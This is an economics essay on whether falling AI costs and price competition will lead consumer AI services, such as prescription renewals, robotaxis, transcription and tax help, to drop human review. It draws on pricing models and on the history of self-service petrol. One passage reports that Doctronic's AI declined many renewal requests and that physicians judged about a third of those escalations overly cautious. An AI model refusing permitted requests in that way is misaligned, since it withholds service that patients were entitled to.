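# Will price competition strip human oversight out of consumer AI services?

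## What counts as human oversight in a consumer AI service, and how is it sold?

Human oversight of a consumer AI service is any arrangement in which a person working for the service can check, correct, stop or take over what the AI does for a customer. Examples include a doctor who approves a prescription renewal that an AI has prepared and a support agent who takes over a complaint that a chatbot could not settle. Many companies, including tax and medical services, now offer the AI's work cheaply or for free and charge separately for the person. The person usually costs more than the AI, so if customers choose mainly by price, services that keep human oversight may lose customers to services that do not.

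*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. An employee who can't correct errors, or who never checks for them, isn't providing oversight by this definition. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less frequent and less severe, which is a harder standard to meet than having a person present. They had high-risk uses such as medicine in mind, but the standard also works for lower-risk services.

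### Forms of oversight

Human review means that a person checks a particular output, and the most thorough kind happens before the customer receives anything. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the pilot's first phase. The practitioner can catch mistakes before they reach the patient, but has to spend time on every case, including the easy ones.

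Other services check a sample of answers after delivery, which mostly protects future customers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. The tutors' job included commenting on at least five conversations a week. Students had already read the AI's answers by the time a tutor saw them, and the logs carried no names, so the tutor could not tell which student had received a bad answer. The lecturer used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once during the study.

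Escalation passes a case from the AI to a person, either because the customer asks or because the system is unsure. A familiar example is the support-page chatbot that customers meet before a live agent. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) suggests that companies give faster access to an agent to customers whom the chatbot has already failed. Escalation costs much less than reviewing everything, but when the AI is confidently wrong and the customer doesn't notice, the case never reaches a person. Companies can also adjust how often the AI escalates. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of requests in the first five months, and reviewing physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company's co-founder said that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That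 may well be medically right, but it also gives the company that pays the doctors some control over how often patients reach them.

In live monitoring, a person watches the AI at work and can step in at once, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven American operators of autonomous vehicles, argues that cars without a safety driver need stricter safeguards on remote help. At Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, remote help is closer to escalation, though it is easily mistaken for live monitoring. Waymo's agents answer specific requests that the car starts, and the car's software can reject their advice, as Futurism reported from the company's letter. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). That is less than two minutes of agent time per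 ride, whereas a safety driver is present for the whole ride.

Finally, a professional may sign the result. Drug Topics (2026) reported that during the early part of the Utah trial, each renewed prescription carries the name of a Doctronic physician. A signature identifies someone who can be held responsible for the outcome. It often comes with a review but does not guarantee one, since a person can sign what they have barely read.

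A single service may go through several of these forms. Doctronic plans to move from physician review of every renewal to a 10% sample, and then to random sampling. In the last phase, the product would look the same to a patient but have far less oversight. Doctronic makes the plan depend on evidence of safety and does not give price as the reason. Physicians reviewing the AI's approvals agreed with 91% of them at first reading. A company may reasonably retire a check that catches very little. The worry about price competition is that companies would drop checks that still catch important errors.

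### Checking an output and offering someone to talk to

Customers can have access to a person who never checks the AI's decisions, though companies and customers often treat such access as oversight. Doctronic's video calls show the difference. A patient whose prescription renewal the AI has not cleared can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026). The company also sells optional video consultations for $39, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The free visit is escalation, because a doctor takes over a decision that the AI did not make. The $39 consultation may involve no oversight, because the doctor could spend it answering questions about side effects without opening the record of what the AI decided.

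The same goes for a support agent who sympathises with a customer but sees only the chatbot's screen and cannot reverse its refusal of a refund. A useful test is whether the person looked at what the AI produced and could have changed it. Conversation has its own value, and some people will pay for it, but the number of customers who buy "human support" may be a poor measure of how many have their results checked.

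A human who checks the AI is also easily confused with a human who replaces it. Rev's *Human Transcription Services* offers an AI transcript at $0.25 a minute and a transcript by people from $1.99 a minute, or $15 against about $119 for an hour of audio. Rev promises at least 95% accuracy within five minutes from the AI and at least 99% within twelve hours from its transcriptionists. Customers who choose the more expensive service are paying for people to do the transcription, not to check the AI's draft. Still, customers who want a person involved pay about eight times as much and wait longer.

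### Four ways of selling it

A company can include human oversight in the price of its service. In Doctronic's first phase, the patient pays $4 per renewal, which includes a physician's authorisation. Waymo's fare likewise includes remote assistance.

A company can reserve human support for customers on a more expensive plan. In the essay *Human*, Reuven Gorsht describes spending fourteen minutes with a company's AI, typing "human" into the chat window, and learning that human support came with plans starting at $29 a month. Gorsht does not name the company, so the story is an example of the arrangement but doesn't show how common it is.

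A service can sell human review as an add-on that the customer buys separately for a particular job. The advertised price then covers only the base product, without human review. Economists call this unbundling when one price used to cover both. Rev's price list works in much the same way, although customers there replace one product with another instead of buying an add-on.

A service can also offer no human review at all, as general chatbots always have. The companies employ people who study the models' behaviour in bulk and retrain them, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, but nobody reads an answer about a lease or a rash before the user receives it. Competition cannot remove a check that these products never had, so the question mainly concerns services that replace a professional or a support desk, where the older version included a person's judgement. Chatbots still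 compete with those services, because a customer who finds a reviewed contract too expensive can ask a chatbot instead. The cheapest rival in many of these markets therefore charges close to nothing.

### Why the human becomes the cost that matters

Suppose a service spends $1 on AI and $9 on a reviewer's time for each customer, so the reviewer is already 90% of the cost. AI prices are falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

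The fall slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other work that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. The table applies three of these rates to the example and holds the reviewer's cost at $9.

| | AI cost | Total with reviewer | Reviewer's share | Reviewed version costs |
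|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.00 | $10.00 | 90% | 10 times the AI alone |
| After a year, 3.2-fold fall | $0.31 | $9.31 | 97% | 30 times |
| After a year, 4.7-fold fall | $0.21 | $9.21 | 98% | 43 times |
| After a year, 13-fold fall | $0.08 | $9.08 | 99% | 118 times |

Even at the slowest rate of decline, the reviewer accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost. A company that keeps its reviewer can pass on a saving of less than a tenth, while a rival without one can cut its price by two thirds or more. Once AI costs eight cents, companies have very little left to save on except the reviewer.

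Several things could soften this. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and a company may spend the savings on a better model. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, objected that investors are subsidising some of today's prices. The $9 can also fall. If the reviewer checks one case in ten, the average is 90 cents per case, and good software may let a reviewer work faster. A company can also hire where wages are lower. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), though lower wages may not be the reason. None of this reduces the cost of human time nearly as fast as the cost of AI is falling, but a seller does have options between full review and no review.

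The dollar gap between the two versions also stays at $9 throughout, so a customer who thinks a check is worth $9 today has the same reason to buy it next year. The offer looks different, though, because adding the check once multiplied the price by ten and now multiplies it by more than a hundred. Determining whether buyers respond to the dollar difference or to the ratio requires data on their behaviour, not just on costs.

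### The worry, and the case for a paid tier

Packin (2025), in *Paywalling humans*, describes a trend of "relegating human customer service to a premium service". Packin argues that this most harms disadvantaged, elderly and disabled customers, and proposes a remedy that includes clear rules on the affordability of human contact. Lévesque (2024), in *Analog Privilege*, argues more broadly that elites can bypass AI systems and get individual treatment from people, while everyone else has to accept the automated version. In one of Lévesque's case studies, on legal help, affluent litigants hire attorneys and others depend on software.

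Both arguments are about who gets to talk to a person. They apply less directly to human review of AI results than they seem to, because Packin writes about customer service. A company could resolve much of that complaint by staffing its telephone line well and still send out every AI result unchecked.

The opposing view is that a paid tier lets customers who want a human pay for one. A columnist for the trade magazine destinationCRM expects AI to handle routine requests while some customers pay for named advisers and scheduled calls because they want certainty. Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton that service involves a trade-off between cost and quality, and that the human touch matters more as the stakes rise. On this view, a single price that includes review makes everyone pay for it. In the example above, a customer who wants only a rough draft would pay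 $9.08 for something that could cost eight cents, and one who cannot afford $9.08 would get nothing. Lévesque partly agrees, accepting that some uses of AI may narrow social divides.

The case for letting customers choose is good where they understand what they are declining, but much weaker where they cannot tell a sound answer from a faulty one, because they then have little basis for deciding whether a check is worth $9. It also assumes that the paid option stays on sale. A company has to keep qualified people available however few customers buy the check, so if sales fall far enough, it may raise the price or close the service.

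### What "stripped out" could mean

The most obvious outcome is that companies stop offering access to a person at any price. Customer service already has examples. When Marketplace (2024) asked Emily Stewart of Business Insider why it is so hard to get a human on the phone, she pointed to what companies have to pay one. Anyone can observe this outcome by trying to buy access to a person.

Alternatively, human review may remain an option that few customers buy. The company can then truthfully say that customers are free to choose it, even though most results go out unchecked. Little is lost if the customers who decline have simple cases, but if they are the people with the least money or the least understanding of the risk, the outcome is close to the one Packin fears.

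Oversight may also survive in name only. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, separates substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off. Review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the AI's output is fluent enough to look right. Faas and colleagues go further and hold that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. Price pressure could make review ceremonial without changing what the company advertises. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the $9 in the example pays for nine minutes of review. Thirty seconds would cost 50 cents, and the customer would still receive a result marked as reviewed by a human.

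## What does economic theory predict once human review is optional?

The predictions of economic theory depend on what customers notice when they choose a service. If customers know exactly what a human check does and costs, many may sensibly stop buying it as AI improves. If some overlook the check or its price, companies can profit from that, and competition does not always stop them. Models of these situations differ on whether human review survives and whether losing it would do much harm.

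### Customers who know what a check is worth

Human review saves a customer money only when the AI has made an error and the reviewer catches it. An informed customer should therefore buy the review if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > price of the review.

Suppose a service that drafts tenancy agreements charges $8 for a human review. The AI makes a serious error in 4% of drafts, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. The review then prevents a loss in 2.4% of cases, so it is worth buying for anyone who would lose more than $333 from an error. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, the review prevents a loss in only 0.6% of cases, and the loss needed to justify the price rises to $1,333. For a customer with $500 at stake, the value of the review falls from $12 to $3, which is less than the $8 charge.

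Demand can therefore shrink without any company misleading anyone. It may shrink even faster than the error rate suggests, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder for a person to spot. If reviewers caught only 30% of them, the threshold would be $2,667. But the formula leaves out people's dislike of risk. Someone who could not absorb a $5,000 loss may reasonably pay more than the average loss that the review prevents. Error rates also vary between customers. A person whose unusual case has a 10% chance of an error should pay for the review with as little as $133 at stake, but only if they know that their case is unusual.

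Falling demand becomes a bigger problem when a company has to cover fixed costs. Suppose the service has 1,000 customers a month, with stakes spread evenly between nothing and $2,000. At the 4% error rate, 83% of them have enough at stake to buy the review. If each review takes $5 of a reviewer's time, the company has about $2,500 a month left to pay for supervision, licences and software. At the 1% error rate, only a third of customers buy, which leaves about $1,000. If the fixed costs are $1,800, the company now loses money on reviews, and no price would cover them, since even the most profitable price, $8.50, leaves only about $1,020.

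Yet the reviews are worth providing in this example. If the company sold them for $5 each, the cost of the reviewer's time, customers would gain about $2,040 in total, which is more than the fixed costs. The company closes the service anyway because it charges everyone the same price and so can't collect the higher amount that customers with the most at stake would pay. It might avoid this by charging in proportion to the sum at stake, or by using an outside firm whose reviewers work for many services.

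In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence described a related problem with quality that a seller includes in the price. A seller with market power chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, the one who would leave if the price rose slightly, rather than the average buyer. Suppose a review costs $9 per customer and is worth $12 to the average customer but only $2 to the marginal one. Including it lets the seller raise its price by only about $2 before customers start to leave, so the seller drops it. If the marginal buyers are the most anxious ones, the seller may instead provide too much review. Selling review as an add-on largely solves Spence's problem, because customers who value it can buy it without the others having to pay. That is a good argument for unbundling in markets with low fixed costs.

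An add-on does not help with losses to other people. If an error in the tenancy agreement would cost the landlord $300 and the tenant $500, then at the 4% error rate a review prevents an average loss of $19.20. Only $7.20 of that is the landlord's, so a landlord who considers only their own losses won't pay $8 for the review. Unless the law makes the landlord or the company pay for the tenant's loss, even well-informed customers will buy too little review.

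### Why some companies would keep the human

Keeping a reviewed version on sale also lets companies avoid competing on price alone. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, modelled companies that first decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, and finally set prices after seeing each other's quality. Two companies with the same quality undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If they choose different qualities, both make a profit, because customers with higher incomes pay more for the better product and the others buy the cheaper one. When the better product improves, the company selling the cheaper one also earns more, because the two compete less directly.

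Many AI services run on similar models, so customers may find it hard to tell the services' unreviewed answers apart. Offering human review is one of the clearer ways for a company to stand out.

The number of quality levels that can survive depends on how much customers' incomes differ. In Shaked and Sutton's main case, the richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, and the market has room for exactly two products. A third product of lower quality would have no buyers, because competition between the better two pushes their prices so low that even the poorest customer would rather buy one of them than take the third for free. If the richest customer has three times the income of the poorest and the two surviving products are close in quality, the better one gets five-sixths of the market.

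This would strongly favor human review, but the model assumes that production costs nothing. A company that spends $9 on a reviewer can't cut its price to almost zero to attract poorer customers, so they stay with the cheaper, unreviewed version. Shaked and Sutton's result is a good reason to expect that a reviewed version can make a profit alongside an unreviewed one, but it is a much weaker guide to how many customers would buy it.

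### Customers who overlook the price of the human

The analysis so far assumes that customers know what the check costs before choosing a service. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson study markets where some customers don't think about an add-on until later. A shrouded attribute is a price or feature that some buyers overlook and that sellers leave hard to see, even though they could reveal it at almost no cost. Printer ink and hotel parking are standard examples. The $29 plan that Reuven Gorsht needed in order to reach a person looks like another.

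The model has three steps:

1. Each company sets a price for its base product and a price for the add-on. It also decides whether to advertise the add-on's price or hide it.
2. Customers choose a company. A share α of them are inattentive buyers, who compare only base prices. The others expect a hidden price to be high, and they can arrange to do without the add-on at a cost of e in money or trouble. A customer of an AI tax service might ask a friend who is an accountant to look over the return.
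3. Customers see the add-on's price, and those who have made no other arrangement buy it. The company can charge at most p̄. Above that price, even these customers would leave, complain or find a last-minute substitute.

Assume for now that the add-on costs nothing to supply. A company can advertise it at e, the most that attentive customers will pay, and sell it to everyone, earning e per customer. Or it can hide a price of p̄ and sell only to the share α of customers who are inattentive, earning an average of αp̄ per customer. Hiding the price is more profitable when α is greater than e/p̄.

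Suppose p̄ is $40, e is $10 and the base product costs $30 to supply. Hiding the add-on is then profitable if more than 25% of customers are inattentive. If 50% are, the add-on brings in an average of $20 per customer. Companies compete for this money by cutting the base price, and in a fully competitive market they cut it by the full $20, to $10. The table compares such a company with an open rival that charges what each product costs to supply.

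| | Company that hides the price | Open rival |
|---|---|---|
| Base product | $10 | $30 |
| Add-on | $40 | $0 |
| Total for an inattentive customer | $50 | $30 |
| Total for an attentive customer | $20, including $10 to avoid the add-on | $30 |

The open rival wins no customers by exposing the $40 charge, even if advertising is free. A customer who was about to pay $50 and sees the rival's advertisement could switch and pay $30. But staying with the company that hides its price, buying the $10 base product and avoiding the add-on would cost only $20 in total, $10 less than switching. This result conflicts with an earlier argument by the economist Carl Shapiro, quoted by Gabaix and Laibson, that competing manufacturers would have good reason to inform buyers in this way.

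Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The company that hides its price has no reason to educate customers either, since it loses $20 on everyone who buys the base product without the add-on. Competition keeps profits down, but the inattentive customers pay for the attentive ones' discount. Half of the customers also waste $10 each to avoid an add-on that costs nothing to supply. If only 20% of customers were inattentive, a hidden price would bring in $8 per customer and an advertised one $10. Companies would advertise the add-on at $10 and sell the base product for $20, so everyone would pay $30.

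Human review costs money to supply, and the higher that cost, the more attractive it is to hide the price, at least when customers have a fairly cheap way to do without the review. *Shrouded Attributes* (Sarver 2024), a set of lecture notes on the model, gives the threshold for an add-on that costs ĉ to supply as (e − ĉ)/(p̄ − ĉ). For a review that takes $9 of a person's time, the threshold falls from 25% to about 3%. Advertising the review at $10 would earn only $1 per sale, while a hidden price of $40 earns $31 from each inattentive customer.

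Customers can learn to notice an add-on fee when they buy the same service repeatedly, as with annual tax filing, but not when they buy it only once, as with a will. Gabaix and Laibson expect a typical add-on fee to start out high and hidden, then become lower and easier to see over time. They also note that new inattentive customers keep arriving and that companies invent new things to hide. Paid human review of AI work is still new in many markets, so its current price may differ from its long-run price.

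### A missing check is not a hidden fee

The hidden-fee model predicts a stripped base product and a profitable, overpriced add-on, which doesn't fit the worry that human review will disappear. A company selling review as the add-on would want to sell as many reviews as possible and would have no reason to stop offering them. Inattentive customers would pay $40 each to have their results checked, while attentive customers would go without. Field studies of hidden fees are therefore better evidence of how companies price human review than of whether it survives.

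The model assumes that customers eventually notice they need the add-on. A printer owner who ignored the price of ink finds out they need more when the cartridge is empty. A customer whose unreviewed contract contains a bad clause may not notice the problem for years, so nothing prompts them to buy a review. A company gains little from hiding the price of something these customers never think to buy. It can still save money by leaving the reviewer out, but the problem then is hidden quality rather than a hidden price.

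Armstrong and Chen (2007), in *Inattentive Consumers and Product Quality*, model this more directly. All customers see every price, but only some see quality. The others assume that every product is good and buy the cheapest. Each company sells either a good product, which costs money to make, or a worthless one, which costs nothing. If every customer sees quality, all companies sell the good product at cost. If no customer does, all companies sell the worthless one, and competition drives its price to zero.

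Most real markets have both attentive customers and inattentive ones, who look only at price. Suppose the good product is worth twice what it costs and 90% of customers are attentive. Armstrong and Chen's formula then gives an 11% chance that a company with one rival sells the worthless product, and a 44% chance if it has nine rivals. As the number of companies grows, the chance approaches one half, whatever the share of attentive customers. So many companies are then competing for the attentive customers that serving the inattentive few becomes just as attractive. With ten companies, attentive customers almost always get the good product, while inattentive ones almost always get the worthless one.

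Of these models, this one comes closest to showing how price competition could remove human review. But the harm would be much smaller than in the model, because an unreviewed AI answer still has considerable value. With a 4% error rate and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, 976 of 1,000 customers would get an equally good result without the reviewer. Because harm is rare, customers would also find it harder to notice that the check is missing. The model also requires that inattentive customers can't tell, or don't ask, whether anyone checked their result. That is plausible for a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it.

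### Why a better service may not drive out a worse one

A good AI service with human review may not show customers what the others lack. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, found that a better product can help a worse one stay profitable. In their model, companies profit from hidden charges, and the visible price can't fall below a floor. Companies at the floor can't return their hidden profits to customers as discounts, so they keep them. Free AI services are close to such a floor, since a company can give its chatbot away but can't easily pay people to use it.

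Suppose a product costs $10 to supply and is worth $20 to customers. Its visible price is zero and its hidden charge is $35, so the company earns $25 on each sale. Two companies that share the market equally each earn $12.50 per customer in the market. Either could reveal the hidden charges and win every customer with an honest price of $20, but it would then earn only $10 per customer, so both keep the charge hidden. With ten companies, each earns $2.50 per customer in the market, and any of them would earn more by switching to the honest price. In this example, then, having many sellers ends the hidden charge. But if the product were worth only $8 to customers, no company could sell it honestly at a profit, and the hidden charge would survive however many companies there were.

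Companies might also sell a better product with an open price, such as a reviewed service alongside an unreviewed one. Attentive customers would then buy the better product, and competition would keep its price close to cost. Inattentive customers would buy the worse one because it looks like a better deal. Even a company that sells mostly the better product would have no reason to explain to them why the other is worse, because they would only switch to a product on which it makes no profit. A reviewed service could therefore stay on sale for years without helping the customers who overlook the need for it.

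An exception is a company that can supply the better product more cheaply than its rivals, which gains by educating customers if its cost advantage is larger than its share of the profits from hidden charges. A service with unusually efficient reviewers might therefore advertise what its competitors leave out. Heidhues and colleagues also show that companies always reveal an add-on if customers didn't know about it but would gladly pay its full price. By that reasoning, companies that sell worthwhile human reviews should advertise them, although rivals with no reviewers would still have no reason to mention them.

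The comparison between a hidden charge and a missing review is imperfect. In the model, the company collects the hidden charge. When a customer loses money because nobody caught an error, the company gains only what it saved on the reviewer. It therefore probably has less reason to keep quiet than in the model, especially if the unreviewed service earns very little.

### When a low price draws attention away from quality

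A service with human review can also lose customers who see both its price and its quality. In *Competition for Attention* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2016), customers give too much weight to whichever of the two differs more, proportionally, between products. If the better product has twice the quality but three times the price, customers focus on price and undervalue quality. If it has three times the quality at twice the price, they give quality too much weight.

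Suppose an unreviewed answer is worth $100 to a customer, a reviewed one is worth $115, and the review adds $9 to the price. A customer who weighed everything correctly would always buy the review, because it adds $15 of value for $9. In the model, the choice depends on the price of the unreviewed answer. The reviewed answer is 15% better, so customers focus on quality as long as the review raises the price by less than 15%, which happens when the unreviewed answer costs more than $60. The table assumes that customers count whichever is less noticeable, price or quality, at half its value.

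| Base price | Price with review | Price ratio | Customers focus on | Review seems to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $89 | 1.11 | Quality | Add $15 of value for $4.50 |
| $20 | $29 | 1.45 | Price | Add $7.50 of value for $9 |
| $1 | $10 | 10 | Price | Add $7.50 of value for $9 |

Customers buy the review when the base product costs $80 but decline it when the product costs $20, even though the review's price and benefit are the same. Falling AI costs can therefore reduce demand for a $9 review by raising the price ratio. In the earlier example, the ratio rose from 10 to 118 within a year when costs fell at the fastest rate.

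Under this model, the main damage may come earlier than those figures imply. In its simplest version, once customers are focusing on price, a ratio of 118 is no worse than a ratio of 1.45, so the dangerous period would be when a service first moves from the price of professional work to the price of software. Bordalo and colleagues also analyse a version in which the weights change gradually, and in that version a rise in the ratio from 10 to 118 could still matter.

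Bordalo and colleagues find that when a cost unrelated to quality falls for every company, quality either falls or stays the same. If customers weighed price and quality correctly, quality would not change. At low prices, any extra charge looks large, so a company that adds quality mainly draws attention to its higher price. Bordalo and colleagues call such markets "commodity magnets" because companies find it hard to escape them. If cheaper AI acts like a fall in this kind of cost, it could lead companies to cut back on human review even if reviewers' wages stay the same.

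Cheaper reviewing has the opposite effect. If quality becomes cheaper for every company to provide, they offer more of it. If one company's cost falls to less than half that of its rivals, it can raise its quality and its price and still win the market. Bordalo and colleagues compare this with Starbucks, which persuaded many Americans to pay more for better coffee. Software that let one company's reviewers check more than twice as many contracts an hour as its rivals' reviewers might have a similar effect.

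Demand for human review also depends on which products customers compare. A $10 reviewed tax return looks expensive next to a free chatbot but very cheap next to an accountant who charges $300 for slightly better work. In the second comparison, the same bias favours the reviewed return. Services with human review may therefore do better in markets where customers still see a professional as the normal choice.

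The ratio between prices probably does not fully explain what customers choose. Bordalo and colleagues cite a study by Hastings and Shapiro of a period when all grades of petrol rose in price by the same amount. The extra cost of premium petrol became a smaller proportion of the price, so a simple ratio rule would predict more sales of premium. Instead, drivers bought less of it, and the drop was too large for their reduced spending power to explain. Bordalo and colleagues attribute the drop to surprise, since an unexpected price rise makes people think about price. Customers' memories of past prices may therefore matter as much as the ratio between current ones.

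### Would more competitors help?

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the number of companies has no effect on whether they hide add-on prices. *Consumer Myopia, Competition and the Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information* (Wenzel, 2014) reaches a different result by changing one assumption. It assumes that more inattentive customers learn about the add-on when more companies advertise its price. Each company that advertises the price therefore leaves fewer inattentive customers for the others to exploit.

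Suppose each company's advertising has a 20% chance of getting through to an inattentive customer. With the same $40 maximum price and $10 cost of avoiding the add-on, a market with two companies can remain open if at most 31% of customers are inattentive to begin with. With five companies, the limit rises to 61%. With eight or more, the market can remain open however many customers are inattentive.

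However, a market where every company hides its price can also stay that way. If half the customers are inattentive and all the other companies are hiding their prices, one company still gains nothing by being open. Wenzel argues that openness becomes the safer choice as the number of companies grows, because a company that hides its price loses more if many others turn out to be open. But if informing customers costs money, extra competitors can make openness less likely, because each company's profit may become too small to cover the cost.

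Wenzel's result applies to hidden prices. In Armstrong and Chen's example of hidden quality, increasing the number of companies from two to ten made the worthless product four times as common. More competition among AI services could therefore make fees for human support easier to see but unreviewed results more common. In Armstrong and Chen's model, making more customers attentive to quality is a more reliable remedy than adding competitors. It always makes companies less likely to sell the worthless product, but it can also raise prices when few customers are attentive, so it does not always leave customers better off.

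## What happened when other businesses made a human or a safety feature an extra?

Petrol stations, banks and airlines have dropped work that employees once did as part of the service, or charged separately for it. Aircraft and car manufacturers have sold safety equipment as an optional extra. In most of these cases few buyers paid for the extra, sometimes even when it was cheap relative to its benefit. The cases differ in how closely they resemble human review of an AI's work. For example, a driver can see whether an attendant has filled the tank, but a customer of an AI service may never learn whether a reviewer would have caught a mistake.

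### Petrol stations after self-service

Attendants once filled almost every car in the United States. About 1% of stations offered self-service in 1969, as Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) note in *Customer-Employee Substitution*. The share was 8% in 1972, 59% in 1982 and 80% in 1992. The rise was partly due to changes in the law. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, count 23 states that barred self-service in 1968. By 1992, only New Jersey and Oregon still did.

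At petrol stations with both full-service and self-service pumps, full service was an add-on that cost about 7% more nationwide in 1982 and 6% to 10% more in eastern Massachusetts in 1987. Basker and colleagues estimate that a station converting one pump to self-service saved about $1,680 a year in wages but lost $5,740 to $10,740 in revenue from the higher full-service price. Stations seem to have charged drivers who disliked pumping petrol far more than it cost to serve them. Even so, by 1992 drivers were pumping close to 80% of the nation's petrol themselves, and Basker and colleagues conclude that stations could not sustain the premium.

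The estimate probably overstates the profit, because it leaves out what a station pays an attendant to wait between cars. As fewer drivers choose full service, each one has to cover more of that cost. The tenancy-agreement service in the previous section had the same problem with its fixed costs.

Drivers had several reasons to stop paying for full service. Oil prices jumped in 1974 and 1979, which made even a small saving attractive, and people who had learned to fill their own tanks had less reason to go back. Attendants also used to check the oil, belts and tyres while the tank filled, which is the part of their job that most resembles reviewing an AI's work. But newer cars could go longer between oil changes, and from the 1980s they had warning lights for faults. These improvements made the attendant's check less useful, just as lower AI error rates would make human review less useful.

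The check had also earned money for the station. One owner recalled that an attendant could easily bring in extra income by opening the bonnet. Stations with repair shops kept more full-service pumps than others, while stations with convenience stores moved faster to self-service. A company may therefore keep a human longer if that person also sells something else.

Full service can survive for a while as a premium product, as it did in South Korea. Self-service stations were very rare there in 2010 and made up a quarter of the market by 2015. Stations that kept their attendants raised their prices and added coffee, car washes and nail salons. That fits the theory that companies avoid a price war by offering different levels of quality. But in the United States, very little of the premium market is left. American petrol stations employed 18,880 service attendants in 2025, against 589,470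 cashiers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) estimates that about 7,000 attendants work in New Jersey. If both figures are right, more than a third of the country's attendants work in the only state that still bans self-service completely.

### What the bans did to prices

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas began as a response to price competition. In the 1940s, a small station offered self-service to undercut its larger rivals. Those rivals petitioned for a ban, citing safety and jobs, and the state passed one in 1949. Safety may have been a fair concern then, because pumps were harder to use and more dangerous than they are now, but the law has stayed. Governor Phil Murphy said in 2019 that trying to reverse it would be "political suicide", according to The Conversation.

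Johnson and Romeo compared the gasoline markets in New Jersey and Oregon, which banned self-service, with what those markets would probably have looked like if self-service had been allowed. They found that the bans raised stations' margins by three to five cents a gallon but did little to protect small stations, although that was one of the stated aims.

Oregon later provided a better test when, in January 2018, it let stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people offer self-service but kept the ban elsewhere. The economist Vitor Melo compared the two groups of counties before and after the change, using daily prices that drivers reported to the GasBuddy app between 2016 and 2019. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Melo reports that prices fell by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon where stations could offer self-service. Melo expects a larger effect in cities, where wages are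 higher.

Dodds, of the motoring organisation AAA, argued in the East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) that the ban was not a significant factor in Oregon's petrol prices, because petrol has long been expensive across the whole western region. But comparing Oregon with its neighbours gives only weak evidence about an effect of four cents, which differences in tax and supply between states can easily hide. Melo's comparison within one state is stronger evidence, and its result falls inside Johnson and Romeo's earlier range.

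A typical fill-up in the 1980s was 10.5 gallons, so the 4.4 cents a gallon added by self-service bans comes to about 46 cents a visit. Drivers who chose full service in 1982 paid an extra 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars, or about $1.16 a visit. The dollars are from different years, but the bans seem to have made an attendant cheaper for drivers who wanted one by making everyone else pay too. That may be reasonable at 46 cents a visit, but it would be harder to defend for an AI service in which the reviewer accounts for 90% of the cost.

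Oregon changed its law again in 2023. Stations in 16 counties may now offer self-service at up to half of their pumps, according to the State of Oregon's *What do the laws allow?*. They must staff the rest and charge the same price at both, so they can't charge drivers extra for an attendant. The listed requirements cover prices, signs and the number of pumps, but not waiting times, so a station could still save money by making drivers wait longer at the staffed pumps.

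The switch to self-service petrol is good evidence of what happens to human workers when customers can easily do and judge the work themselves. Most drivers who gave up the attendant got the same petrol for less money, but without a human reviewer, customers cannot be nearly as sure that they are getting the same tax return.

### Tellers, phone agents and alarm monitoring

In 1995, the First National Bank of Chicago began charging some customers $3 to use a teller for transactions that a cash machine could handle. Most banks did not follow, and teller service mostly remained part of the ordinary account. According to research cited by Basker and colleagues, teller jobs lasted because cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, so banks opened more branches, and the remaining tellers spent more time on customer relationships.

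Tellers stayed while their work changed, so their case is more encouraging about jobs than about oversight. An AI tax service could likewise keep its human staff but move them into sales and customer support, leaving nobody to check returns.

Airlines charge for human contact more explicitly. In 2026, American Airlines charged $50 to book a ticket by phone with a person, while Hawaiian, JetBlue and Spirit charged $25, according to The Independent. None of them described the fee as a way to bypass AI. A flat fee adds proportionally more to the price of a cheap ticket.

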